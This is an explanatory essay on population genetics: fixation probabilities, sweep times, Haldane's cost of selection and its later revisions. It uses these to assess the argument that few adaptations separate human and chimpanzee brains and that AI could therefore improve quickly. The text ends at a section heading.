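# How many adaptations made the human brain, and what the number implies for how fast AI could improve

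## What is the argument, and how does a useful mutation spread?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago. In the few hundred thousand generations since, the human line acquired a much larger brain, language, and the habit of building on what earlier generations learned. Natural selection produced at least part of this difference. An adaptation is a heritable change that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how genetic variants become common or rare, can estimate how fast adaptations accumulate, so it is reasonable to ask roughly how many went into the human brain.

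Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat the number of adaptations that made the human brain as evidence about how fast AI could improve. If evolution, which is slow and unguided, turned an ape's brain into a human one with few changes, the two brains may differ little in engineering terms. Engineers, or AI systems doing engineers' work, might then make similar advances in AI quickly.

### The argument in outline

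The argument comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. His blog post of 3 November 2007, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used two textbook formulas to work out how slowly a single useful mutation spreads. His post of the following day, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, discussed how much information selection can add to a genome. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applied this reasoning to the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one again. Together, the three works make an argument in four steps.

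1. Natural selection is slow. A useful mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population, and most useful mutations die out first.
2. The human line has had only a few hundred thousand generations since it split from the chimpanzee line, so selection can have made only a limited number of changes to the brain.
3. Those changes went with a very large gain in ability.
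4. A designer with foresight can plan several parts together and copy a good idea at once, and so could make comparable gains much sooner.

This raises two separate questions, how many changes there were and what the number implies. A geneticist could list every change that altered the human brain and still not know whether an engineer would find the next improvement easy. The engineering conclusion might also survive a large count, since ten thousand small edits is not many by the standards of software. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument relies heavily on the claim that intelligence did not get harder for selection to improve as brains got better. But the count has to come first, and it starts with what happens to a single mutation.

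### Mutation, selection and drift

A mutation is a change in DNA, usually a copying error. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and Yudkowsky's second post gives an error rate of roughly one per hundred million bases per generation. A child inherits two copies of the genome, so it starts life with about 60 new mutations. Most have no effect, and some are harmful. The rare useful ones, which geneticists call beneficial mutations, raise the expected number of surviving offspring.

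The selection coefficient, *s*, measures how much a useful mutation helps its bearers reproduce. If *s* = 0.03, they have on average 1.03 times as many surviving offspring as those without the mutation.

A useful mutation helps its bearers only on average. The first person to carry an excellent mutation may die young, or may pass the other copy of the gene to every child. Genetic drift is the change in a variant's frequency through this kind of luck, and it is stronger in small populations. Its strength depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population, stable and randomly mating, that would drift as much as the real one does. Famines, migrations and unequal family sizes all make the effective size smaller than the actual number of people. A common long-run estimate for human ancestors is around 10,000, even though more people than that were usually alive.

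A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Geneticists call the replacement of an old variant by a new one a substitution, and the rise of a beneficial variant from rarity to fixation a selective sweep. When a parent makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome exchange stretches of DNA, a process called recombination. This allows two useful mutations that arose in different people to end up on one chromosome in a descendant. In a species without recombination, the lineages carrying the two mutations would compete until one died out.

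### Most useful mutations disappear

The chance that a single new beneficial mutation reaches fixation is about 2*s*. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces this result to the British geneticists Ronald Fisher, who set up the problem in 1922, and J. B. S. Haldane, who solved it a few years later. Their method treats the early spread of a mutation as a family tree that may die out.

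Suppose that each copy of the mutation leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, following a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events) with mean 1 + *s*. Call the chance that the line survives for good π. The line dies out only if the line of every copy in the next generation dies out too, and this condition gives the equation

1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π).

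For small *s* the solution is close to π = 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of fixing. Under the same Poisson assumption, it has a 36% chance of vanishing in the first generation. A 10% advantage is enormous, but Charlesworth notes that a large population still loses about 80% of the mutations that have one.

The formula doesn't include population size because chance determines whether a mutation takes hold while it is still rare, when the rest of the population hardly affects it. But population size does affect how often the mutation arises. Yudkowsky estimates in his first post that in a population of a million, a particular copying error recurs about once in a hundred generations. Each recurrence has the same 6% chance of taking hold, so it takes about 1,700 generations on average for one to succeed. In a population of 100,000, it takes ten times as long.

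That wait is for one particular change at one particular base, but selection seldom depends on a single specific mutation. Charlesworth's example is resistance to malaria, where many different mutations have spread in human populations under the same pressure. The more ways there are to solve a problem, the less the wait for any one of them matters.

### How long a sweep takes

For a mutation that does survive, a standard estimate gives the number of generations *t* that the sweep takes among *N* individuals:

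*t* = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Selection multiplies the ratio of bearers to non-bearers by about 1 + *s* every generation, or roughly e^(*st*) over *t* generations. A new mutation starts as one copy among *N*, so the ratio starts at about 1/*N*. When only one non-bearer is left, the ratio is about *N*. It has therefore grown by a factor of about *N*², and solving e^(*st*) = *N*² for *t* gives the formula.

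With *s* = 0.03 and *N* = 100,000, a useful mutation takes about 768 generations to spread through the whole population. It needs some 310 generations to reach 10% of the population, fewer than 150 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 310 to reach fixation. In a population of 500,000 the total is 875 generations, so five times as many people add only 14% to the time. As Roberts and Josephs (2026) point out in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, the selection coefficient, *s*, matters far more because it stands outside the logarithm. If the advantage is one-third as large, the sweep takes three times as long.

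Yudkowsky calls 3% "pretty darned large, as mutations go", and measurements now support this. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) tracked variants through the genomes of 15,836 ancient people spanning 18,000 years. It found 479 places in the genome where selection had pushed a variant steadily up or down. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, with a range from 0.43% to 4.3%. Weak selection is hard to detect, so the typical useful mutation probably has a smaller effect than the ones found. The table applies the two formulas to several cases, assuming 25 years per generation.

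| Advantage (*s*) | Population (*N*) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 | 69,000 |
| 0.86% | 100,000 | 1.7% | 2,677 | 67,000 |

Many sweeps can run at once in different parts of the genome, though the limit on how many is a separate question that has long been disputed. If they could only happen one at a time, 300,000 generations would be enough for about 390 sweeps if each mutation gave a 3% advantage, or about 110 at 1%.

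But some changes have to wait until others are common. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to people who also carry variant A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixing is 0.1%. In his first post, Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each such step and estimates that a complex adaptation with many interlocking parts takes several million years. That looks too slow even by his own formula. In a reply to a reader, he granted that B comes under significant selective pressure once half the population carries A. A reaches that point halfway through its sweep, after 384 generations in the first case above, so a chain of dependent steps can move about twice as fast as a chain of completed sweeps.

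The point about order still holds after the correction. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky calls it "serial depth" and uses it to explain why human brains look to him like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with many small adjustments rather than new organs, even though selection on brains probably became much more intense in the human line. Stronger selection can speed up each sweep and allow more independent sweeps to happen at the same time. It helps much less when many mutations must spread in sequence, each depending on the one before.

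### When the formulas hold

Both formulas apply to a new mutation with a small, constant advantage in a large population of steady size. Each of these conditions can fail, and some failures matter more than others.

Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, prove a more general version of the 2*s* rule for the chance of fixation. For a broad class of models, the chance is 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. In the Poisson case the variance is about 1, so the formula reduces to 2*s*. The variance is higher if a few individuals leave most of the descendants, and at a variance of 2 the chance for a mutation with a 3% advantage drops from 6% to 3%. The chance also falls in a shrinking population and rises in a growing one. Here *s* is the advantage of carrying a single copy, because people almost never inherit two copies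 of a rare mutation. A recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies, is much less likely to fix than 2*s* suggests.

The rule also breaks down when selection is very weak. Set *s* to zero and it gives no chance at all, yet drift alone fixes a neutral mutation with probability 1/(2*N*) in a species with two copies of each chromosome. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura found a formula that covers both cases, which *fixation of new alleles* gives as

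chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−4*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)),

where *p* is the variant's starting frequency and *N* the effective population size. Selection has little grip when 4*Ns* is well below 1. For an effective size of 10,000, that means an advantage well below one part in 40,000.

The derivation above treats growth as smooth from the first copy to the last, but drift makes it irregular when the mutation is very rare or nearly fixed. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019), also by Charlesworth, accounts for this and finds that sweep times vary a good deal around their mean, even in very large populations. They depend little on whether one copy of the mutation is enough to give the full benefit. Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, gives the mean for species like ours, with drift included, as (4/*s*) ln(2*Ns*).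 If *s* is the advantage of two copies, and one copy gives half of it, a mutation worth 3% in a single copy takes about 630 generations to fix in a population of 100,000. That is less than the 768 derived above, because the mutations that survive tend to be those that happened to spread quickly at first, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

A changing environment matters more. One variant of the gene *TYK2* makes people who carry two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis. Akbari and colleagues found that its frequency in West Eurasia rose from almost zero to about 9% between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with an advantage of 2.3%. Selection then reversed, perhaps because different diseases had become common, and the frequency fell to about 3%. The formula, which assumes a constant advantage, would have predicted a sweep. That is a strong assumption over the tens of thousands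 of years most sweeps need, though it is probably safer for a mutation that improves general health or brain function than for one that protects against a particular germ.

### Adaptation without a full sweep

Selection can also act on variants that are already present in a population. Any population carries many that were neutral or slightly harmful until conditions changed, and these have already survived the early phase in which chance eliminates most new mutations. By Kimura's formula, a new mutation with a 0.1% advantage in an effective population of 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of fixing, whereas a variant with the same advantage that already stands at 5% has a chance of about 86%. Existing variants also spread faster. With a 3% advantage, a variant at 5% needs about 98 generations to reach half the population, against 384 for a new mutation in a population of 100,000. Geneticists call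 it a soft sweep when selection starts from existing variants or when several mutations of the same gene rise together, and a hard sweep when one new mutation takes over.

A trait can also change a lot without any single variant changing much in frequency. This can happen with polygenic traits such as height, which many variants influence, each with a small effect. If a trait depends on 1,000 variants of equal effect, all at a frequency of 50%, and each rises by one percentage point, the population average moves by 0.9 of a standard deviation. The average person is then roughly at the cutoff for what used to be the top fifth. With an advantage of 0.1% per copy, this takes about 40 generations, or a thousand years. A hard sweep at the same advantage would take more than 18,000 generations in a population of 10,000.

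Whether one mutation sweeps or many variants shift slightly depends largely on how many sites could supply the useful change. Höllinger, Pennings and Hermisson (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation*, modelled a trait, such as resistance to a pathogen, that a mutation at any one of many sites can supply. Once enough individuals are resistant by one route or another, selection no longer spreads the mutations further. The outcome depended on twice the effective population size, multiplied by the mutation rate per site and the number of alternative sites. When this product is below about 0.1, one mutation sweeps; when it is above about 100, many variants shift slightly; and across the wide range in between, several sites undergo partial sweeps. For a model population of 10,000 and one copying error per hundred million bases, 0.1 corresponds to about 500 bases at which a mutation would produce the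 trait, and 100 to about 500,000. Mutations at many sites could plausibly affect a trait as complicated as brain growth, which would put it nearer the upper end, although the model's assumption that all sites are interchangeable makes small shifts more likely.

The human evidence supports the same conclusion. Akbari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that hard sweeps were rare across human evolution as a whole. In their own data from the past 10,000 years, selection changed the frequency of hundreds of variants but did not bring most of them close to fixation.

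This weakens step 2 of the argument in its simplest form, in which each improvement to the brain waits for a mutation to arise and then sweep, but how much depends on the timescale. Fast polygenic change draws on existing variation. *Rapid Evolutionary Adaptation in Response to Selection on Quantitative Traits* finds that a trait's average approaches a new optimum at a rate proportional to the genetic variation already present. Over longer periods, that variation is lost. By a formula that Charlesworth credits to the American geneticist Sewall Wright, drift alone reduces the number of sites that still vary by a fraction 1/(2*N*) per generation, where *N* is the effective population size. If *N* is 10,000, less than one in a million of the sites that varied when humans and chimpanzees split would still vary after 300,000 generations. Apart from the few variants that selection keeps at middling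 frequencies, all the variants from that time have either become fixed or disappeared, and newer mutations have supplied the variation since. Small shifts in ancient populations therefore do end up as fixed differences between humans and chimpanzees, but without the rapid sweep that leaves a clear mark on the surrounding DNA, so a search for such marks will miss many of them.

### Adaptations, substitutions, genes and bits

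"How many changes?" has at least four answers, because people count four different things.

An adaptation is a change in what an organism is like or can do. Akbari and colleagues found selection for lighter skin in West Eurasia at nine places in the genome, and probably at a tenth. That counts as one adaptation but nine or ten variants under selection. A single variant may also alter several traits at once, so adaptations can outnumber variants.

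An adaptive substitution is a variant that selection has carried to fixation. It is the natural unit for comparing two species, and the two formulas above apply most directly to it. But counting substitutions leaves out adaptations that have not reached fixation. For example, the variant behind blood group B rose from almost nothing to about 10% in West Eurasia over the last 6,000 years, with an advantage of 2.7%. Selection plainly favoured it, but it would not be counted because it has not fixed.

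The number of genes affected can be smaller or larger than the number of substitutions. Several substitutions may fall within one gene, which makes the gene count smaller. But a single substitution in DNA that controls other genes may change the activity of hundreds of them, so the list of genes whose activity differs between human and chimpanzee brains can be far longer than the list of mutations responsible.

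Bits measure the amount of selection, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children breed, selection has halved the possibilities three times, which is 3 bits. Real selection achieves less, because luck accounts for many of the deaths. There is no fixed ratio between bits of selection and altered DNA bases. Specifying one of the four possible bases takes 2 bits, but when a copying error duplicates an entire gene and the duplicate proves useful, very little selection adds thousands of functional bases. Yudkowsky made this point in the discussion under his second post, where he said that his limit of about one bit per generation was "not a speed limit on altered DNA bases". In the same post he tried to derive a ceiling of 25 megabytes on the useful content of the human genome, but the derivation failed when he tested it in a simulation.

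The limits in steps 1 and 2 of the argument apply to substitutions or bits, but the gain in step 3 is in what brains can do. Connecting the two requires an estimate of how many substitutions a typical improvement to the brain took, and neither formula provides one.

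## How many useful mutations can selection spread at once?

If sweeps had to happen one after another, the human line would have had time for only 110 to 390 of them at advantages of 1% to 3%. The arithmetic of a single sweep would allow a hundred to run at once, but a shortage of offspring might prevent it. A variant spreads only if those who lack it leave fewer descendants than those who have it, so each sweep requires its own deaths or missing births, and a slow-breeding species can sustain few of these losses.

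"The Cost of Natural Selection", a 1957 paper by J. B. S. Haldane reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), begins with the same difficulty in cattle breeding. If only one cow in a hundred has all the qualities a farmer wants, the farmer can't breed only from such cows, because they would produce too few calves to replace the herd. The paper also uses the example of the peppered moth, whose dark form replaced the pale one in sooty parts of England. If selection on ten other independent traits had been as strong as selection on colour, only one in 1,024 moths of the original type would have survived.

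### The cost of one sweep

The calculation is simplest for a haploid organism, which has one copy of each chromosome. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population of *N* carries a useful variant, and non-carriers survive to breed at 1 − *s* times the rate of carriers. There are (1 − *p*)*N* non-carriers, so in each generation *s*(1 − *p*)*N* of them die who would have lived if they had carried the variant. Haldane called these selective deaths, and he counted a birth that never happens as a death. The cost of selection is the total number of selective deaths over the sweep.

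Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, give a short derivation. The variant's frequency rises at the rate d*p*/d*t* = *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, so a small rise d*p* takes a time d*t* = d*p* / [*sp*(1 − *p*)]. Adding up the selective deaths from the starting frequency *p*₀ to fixation, in multiples of the population size, gives

cost = ∫ *s*(1 − *p*) d*t* = ∫ d*p*/*p* = −ln(*p*₀).

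The total number of selective deaths needed to spread a variant doesn't depend on its selection coefficient, because a larger advantage causes more deaths per generation but for fewer generations. Relative to population size, the total depends only on the logarithm of the variant's starting frequency. A variant that starts at one in 10,000 requires selective deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size, compared with 13.8 times for one that starts at one in a million and 2.3 times for one that starts at 10%. Most of the deaths occur while the variant is rare. The rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 requires deaths equal to 4.6 times the population size, but the rise from 50% to 100% requires only 0.7 times.

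Haldane observed that spreading a variant with a barely detectable effect takes as many deaths as spreading one that transforms the animal. So even a firm limit on the number of substitutions would not limit how much a brain could change.

Humans are diploid, with two copies of each chromosome, and this usually doubles the number of selective deaths needed to spread a variant. In the standard case, the survival rates of people with two, one and no copies of the variant are in the ratio 1 : 1 − *s* : 1 − 2*s*. There are 2*s*(1 − *p*)*N* selective deaths per generation, while the variant still spreads at the rate *sp*(1 − *p*). The total is −2 ln(*p*₀) times the population size, or 18.4 times for a variant that starts at one in 10,000. Many of these deaths do little to spread the variant, because people with one copy still die more often than people with two. Recessive variants require far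 more deaths, because they help almost nobody while they are rare. Haldane calculated a total of about 105 times the population size for a recessive variant that starts at 1%.

Several refinements change these figures only slightly. Kimura and Crow found that drift adds about one to the cost, because some selective deaths occur while spreading variants that are later lost by chance. For a 1% advantage in a haploid population of 10,000, the cost rises from 9.2 to 10.2. A slow change in the environment lowers the cost, since a variant can become more common before it is useful. In one of their examples, the environment takes 20,000 generations to change, and the cost falls from 13.8 to 11.3.

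### One substitution every 300 generations

Haldane thought that most diploid sweeps would require selective deaths totaling between 10 and 100 times the population size, and he took 30 times as a representative figure. If a population completes one substitution every *n* generations on average, selective deaths in each generation must equal 30/*n* of the population. He thought that most species could sustain about 10%. Setting 30/*n* = 0.1 gives *n* = 300, or one substitution every 300 generations.

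This is the average gap between substitutions, and many sweeps can overlap. A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 1,840 generations to rise from a frequency of 0.01% to 99.99%, so at Haldane's rate about six such sweeps would be running at any time. At a 0.1% advantage there would be about 60, each taking ten times as long. Stronger selection therefore reduces the number of sweeps under way at once without changing the number finished per thousand generations.

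The 10% was Haldane's guess. He defined the intensity of selection as ln(*s*₀/*S*), where *s*₀ is the survival rate of the best type and *S* that of the whole population. For humans, he used births in a London district, where 95.5% of all babies survived birth and the first month, against 98.5% of those weighing between 7.5 and 8.5 pounds, which gives an intensity of 0.03. In a more extreme case, where selection halved a species' capacity to reproduce, the gap would be 43 generations. A gap of 7.5 generations would cut average fitness to 2% of the best possible, which in his view "would hardly be compatible with survival". He chose 300 generations as a more probable figure between these cases and no selection at all, and predicted at the end of the paper that his conclusions would "need drastic revision".

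### Kimura's argument for neutral evolution

Haldane's figure became important in 1968, when Motoo Kimura compared it with the first data on how fast proteins evolve. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) sets out the arithmetic. A protein 100 amino acids long changed about once in 28 million years. Across a whole mammalian genome, that meant one substitution every 1.8 years. For an animal that breeds at the age of two, this is about one per generation, some 300 times Haldane's rate. By his formula, the average animal's fitness would be e^(−30) of the ideal, or about one ten-trillionth. Nelson's essay defends a strict limit and draws on the creationist writer Walter ReMine, so its conclusions need more caution than its historical account.

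Biologists called the conflict Haldane's dilemma. Kimura resolved it by proposing that most substitutions are neutral. A neutral variant spreads by drift, which requires no selective deaths, so any number can spread at once. This idea became the neutral theory of molecular evolution. According to *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, the biologists King and Jukes soon added arguments that didn't depend on Haldane's work, including one based on the nearly constant rate at which proteins change.

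Haldane's limit now gives the theory much less support. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) cite later estimates that selection drove a large fraction of amino acid substitutions in some species, along with experiments in which fruit flies adapted measurably from one season to the next. Some of the estimates may be too high, since they can include neutral variants that spread only because they lay close to a useful one. Most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees still appear to be neutral. But if a large share of protein changes in other animals is adaptive, either those species exceeded Haldane's limit or he set it too low.

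### The ideal individual who does not exist

Haldane's figure of 300 depends on comparing the average member of a population with one that carries every useful variant now spreading. Warren Ewens objected in 1970 that no such individual is likely to exist. If 100 variants have each spread to half the population, the chance that a haploid individual carries all of them is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The average animal in Kimura's calculation is therefore far less fit only when compared with an animal that probably doesn't exist.

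Ewens instead compared the average with the best individual likely to be alive, in a calculation that Matheson and colleagues reconstruct. It starts from the variance in fitness. In each generation a sweep adds *s*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Since *sp*(1 − *p*) is the amount by which *p* rises in that generation, and *p* rises from almost 0 to 1, the total over the sweep is *s*. With one sweep starting every *n* generations, the variance at any time is about *s*/*n*, and its square root is the standard deviation. In a population of a million, the fittest individual is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the gap between this individual and the average can be at most Haldane's 10%, then

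4.9 × √(*s*/*n*) = 0.1.

For *s* = 0.01 this gives a gap of *n* = 24 generations, which Matheson and colleagues round to about 20. That is more than ten times as fast as Haldane's rate, keeping his 10% unchanged. The selection coefficient no longer cancels, so a smaller advantage shortens the gap, to only two or three generations at *s* = 0.001. The gap is also slightly shorter in small populations, because their fittest member is not as far above the mean. At the human line's effective size of about 10,000, the fittest individual is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the gap at *s* = 0.01 falls to about 15 generations.

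### When one death counts towards many sweeps

In 1968, John Maynard Smith and J. A. Sved had already challenged another of Haldane's assumptions, that each variant causes its own separate deaths. Animals often compete for a limited number of territories or mates, and the losers may be those that lack many useful variants at once. In the extreme case, which geneticists call truncation selection, only individuals above a certain rank survive.

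The difference can be very large. In the earlier example of a polygenic trait, 1,000 variants each rose from 50% to 51% and moved the average by 0.9 of a standard deviation. The diploid formula gives 2 ln(0.51/0.50), or about 0.04, deaths per member of the population for each rise, and so about 40 for all 1,000. But a breeder who removes the bottom half of a herd raises the average of the remaining animals by 0.8 of a standard deviation, and if the trait is fully heritable, their offspring keep the whole gain. The breeder gets nearly the same change in one generation, with one death for each survivor.

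In Maynard Smith's own calculation, as Nelson reports it, half the population died in each generation. Selection could then act on at least 25,000 variants at once, each with an advantage of 1%. If each variant affected survival independently, an average individual with half of the 25,000 variants would have a fitness of e^(−125) relative to an individual with all of them.

In real populations, accidents and infections kill animals of every rank, which weakens the effect. Matheson and colleagues add that Maynard Smith assumed the surviving half could always produce enough young to refill the population. So it is unclear how much of his result comes from the interaction between variants and how much from the assumed supply of offspring.

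Interaction can also make selection slower. Kimura and Crow calculated the cost of spreading two variants together in a haploid population, with each starting at a frequency of one in a thousand. The cost is 13.8 if their effects add, about 57 if the pair is worth twelve times as much as either alone, and about 1,006 if neither has any effect without the other. While both variants are rare, almost no individual has the pair, so most selective deaths do little to spread it. This slows the evolution of adaptations with interlocking parts, in addition to the wait for one part to become common before the next is useful. Kimura and Crow thought that variants spreading at the same time rarely depend on each other this strongly, and that diminishing returns were more likely.

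Haldane had considered whether selecting several variants together would require fewer deaths. If three variants each occur in one bacterium in 10,000, one bacterium in 10¹² might carry all three by chance. Selecting its descendants might be quicker, but −ln(10⁻¹²) is exactly three times −ln(10⁻⁴), so the number of deaths is the same as when the variants are selected separately. Grant and Flake (1974), in *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, argued that some forms of linkage and some population structures avoid the restriction, although they described the conditions as special.

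Linkage also limits the rate. When a useful mutation arises on a chromosome that lacks another useful variant already spreading nearby, the two compete until recombination joins them, and the newer one usually disappears. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, modelled a population with an endless supply of useful mutations and found that this interference limits the rate to roughly one substitution per centimorgan per 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome with about a 1% chance of recombination in each generation, and the human genome has roughly 3,500 of them, so the limit for the whole genome is about 17 substitutions per generation. This is far above any of the rates given so far. In the human line, interference probably mattered mainly where several useful mutations arose close together.

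### A limit from the supply of offspring

Ewens removed the imaginary individual from the argument, but each sweep still requires deaths, and a population has only so many offspring to lose. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein independently rebuilt the limit on this basis. In their model each of *N* haploid adults has *k* offspring. The population needs only *N* of these to replace itself, so its reproductive excess is (*k* − 1)*N*. If all of the excess goes to selective deaths, a fraction 1/*k* of the young survives each generation. Sweeps at a spacing of *n* generations reduce survival by a factor of e^(ln(*p*₀)/*n*) on average, and setting this equal to 1/*k* gives

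*n* = −ln(*p*₀) / ln(*k*).

The model can account for random deaths before selection with a lower *k*. With *p*₀ at one in 10,000 and *k* = 1.1, the equivalent of Haldane's 10%, the spacing is 97 generations. Most of the difference from Haldane's 300 comes from using the haploid cost of 9.2 instead of his 30. Using the diploid cost of 18.4 doubles the spacing.

| Offspring per adult available to selection (*k*) | Generations per substitution, haploid | Generations per substitution, diploid |
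|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 97 | 193 |
| 1.25 | 41 | 83 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 45 |
| 2 | 13 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 20 |

In the last row, each woman has five children and every loss among them is due to selection. Nelson assumes the same fertility and also gets about ten generations, although he is defending Haldane. In any real population, many children die for reasons unrelated to their genes, so the true *k* must be lower, but there is no particular reason for it to be 1.1.

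This method gives 97 generations and Ewens's gives 24 because they treat a missing variant differently. In the Nei and Felsenstein model, lacking a variant kills a fraction *s* of the young, whatever other members of the population carry. If 20 variants with a 1% advantage are each halfway through a sweep, about 10% of the young die for lack of them, even though nobody alive has all 20. In Ewens's calculation, only differences between living individuals matter. Resistance to a deadly infection is closer to the Nei and Felsenstein model, while competition for food, mates or allies is closer to Ewens's. Much of what a better brain does for an ape is probably to help it compete in these ways, which would favour Ewens's faster rate.

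Nei and Felsenstein also disagreed about what happens at the limit. Nei had in mind a crowded population of constant size, where a shortage of offspring only slows the sweeps. Felsenstein attributed the cost to a worsening environment, and argued that a population goes extinct if it can't produce enough offspring to meet that cost. On his view, a favourable mutation that spreads when the environment has not changed imposes no cost, and makes the population better able to bear future costs. Many improvements to the brain could have been of this kind. Kimura and Crow had already answered a similar argument by saying that environments are always getting worse, partly because competing species keep evolving.

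Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, calculated that fewer than −(*N*/2) ln(1 − *L*) sites could evolve at the same time, where *N* is the effective population size and *L* is roughly the reproductive excess available to selection. For *N* = 10,000 and *L* = 0.1, the limit is 527 sites. But by the haploid formula, 527 simultaneous sweeps fit within a 10% reproductive excess only if each variant has an advantage of about 0.04%. Each sweep then takes around 46,000 generations, so the population still completes only about one sweep every 90 generations.

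### Measuring selective deaths in plants

For more than fifty years, researchers making these arguments kept returning to Haldane's figure of 10%, for which he had very little evidence. Matheson and colleagues were the first to try to use one data set to measure both the reproductive excess and the share of deaths that are selective.

Matheson and colleagues first extended the Nei and Felsenstein model to life cycles with any number of stages. At each stage, the reproductive excess is the number of individuals who come through it minus the smallest number that would let the population recover its size by the next cycle. When selection acts at only one stage, the earlier formula still holds. When it acts at several, deaths at one stage change how many the population can withstand at another. The death of a mature tree, for example, reduces the supply of seeds, but it also opens a gap in the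 canopy where a sapling can grow. The net effect depends on how crowding regulates the population, which differs among species. They concluded that no general formula for a speed limit exists in such cases, although each population still has a limit.

The data came from an earlier experiment on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that geneticists often study. The experimenters had grown 517 inbred lines at two locations, with high or low water and high or low planting density, making eight conditions in all. At high density they sowed 30 seeds of one line in each pot and followed them to adulthood. At low density they sowed about ten and followed one seedling chosen at random. Matheson and colleagues used the best-surviving line in each condition as the standard, after correcting for the fact that the top line among 517 is partly lucky. In every other line, they counted deaths in excess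 of the standard's rate as selective.

The selective share of deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95%. It was highest in densely planted pots with little water in Madrid, and generally lower where water was plentiful. The plants also produced many more seeds than they needed to replace themselves, especially with plenty of water. The experiment did not measure how many seeds land somewhere suitable, but this result held across a tenfold range of assumptions about that number.

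The experiment shows that 10% is not a general biological ceiling. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the plants could evolve, for three reasons. First, Haldane's 10% was roughly a share of the whole generation, whereas the plant figures are shares of deaths. In the London births, for example, about two-thirds of the deaths were selective by his definition, but those selective deaths amounted to only 3% of the babies. Second, not all selective deaths help complete sweeps. Some remove harmful mutations, and some make a variant more common in a dry year and less common again in a wet one. Third, survival probably differs much more among 517 inbred lines than among members of one interbreeding population.

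The gap between a weed and an ape is even wider. One plant can lose nearly all its seeds and still replace itself, whereas a woman seldom has more than 20 children and usually has far fewer. Growing the plants in pots also protected them from many of the random deaths that occur in the wild. Matheson and colleagues say the conditions were not natural and call for studies of less fertile species with more deaths from outside causes.

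### Selective deaths in humans

The London births are a poor guide to how much selection humans can sustain. They cover only one month of life, and a baby's weight depends on its mother's health as well as its genes. The best weight was also in the middle of the range, so selection was holding birth weight steady. In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed using the variance in the number of children people have. Kimura and Crow considered this easier to measure than the gap between the average and the favoured type. But much of the variance comes from luck, so it gives only an upper bound on the strength of selection.

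Ancient DNA allows a rough check. Suppose the 479 variants Akbari and colleagues found under selection in West Eurasia were all spreading at once, each at a frequency of 50%, and every copy gave the median advantage of 0.86%. By Haldane's method, the average person's fitness would then be a little under 2% (e^(−4.1)) of the fitness of someone with two copies of every variant. Haldane thought about this level was hardly compatible with survival, yet the population of West Eurasia grew enormously over the period.

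Under the same assumptions, Ewens's method gives a standard deviation in fitness of about 13%, so the fittest person in a million would have about 65% more surviving children than average. In a stable population that means 3.3 children instead of 2, which is well within human capacity. That 65% is also several times Haldane's 10%, so if the assumptions are even roughly right, his cap was too low for people as well as for weeds.

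The assumptions are generous, since selection on some of these variants may have been weaker, or absent, for part of the period. Farming populations were also larger than those of earlier human ancestors and faced new diseases, which may have made selection unusually intense. Foragers a million years ago may have had fewer children to lose, or lost more of them to accidents unrelated to their genes.

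## How much information can selection write into a genome and keep there?

Haldane's limit applies to the number of substitutions, regardless of the size of their effects. Other researchers have measured selection in bits instead. If half of all offspring fail to reproduce, selection has halved the possibilities once, so the species seems to gain at most one bit per generation across all useful variants combined. Over the 300,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split, the total would be at most 300,000 bits, or 37.5 kilobytes, about 6,000 words of plain text.

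A limit this tight would greatly strengthen the argument about AI. Everything selection added to turn an ape into a human, in body and brain together, would fit in a file someone could read in half an hour. The limit holds fairly well for large populations that reproduce without sex. It is wrong for species like ours, though researchers disagree about how far off it is.

### From selective deaths to bits

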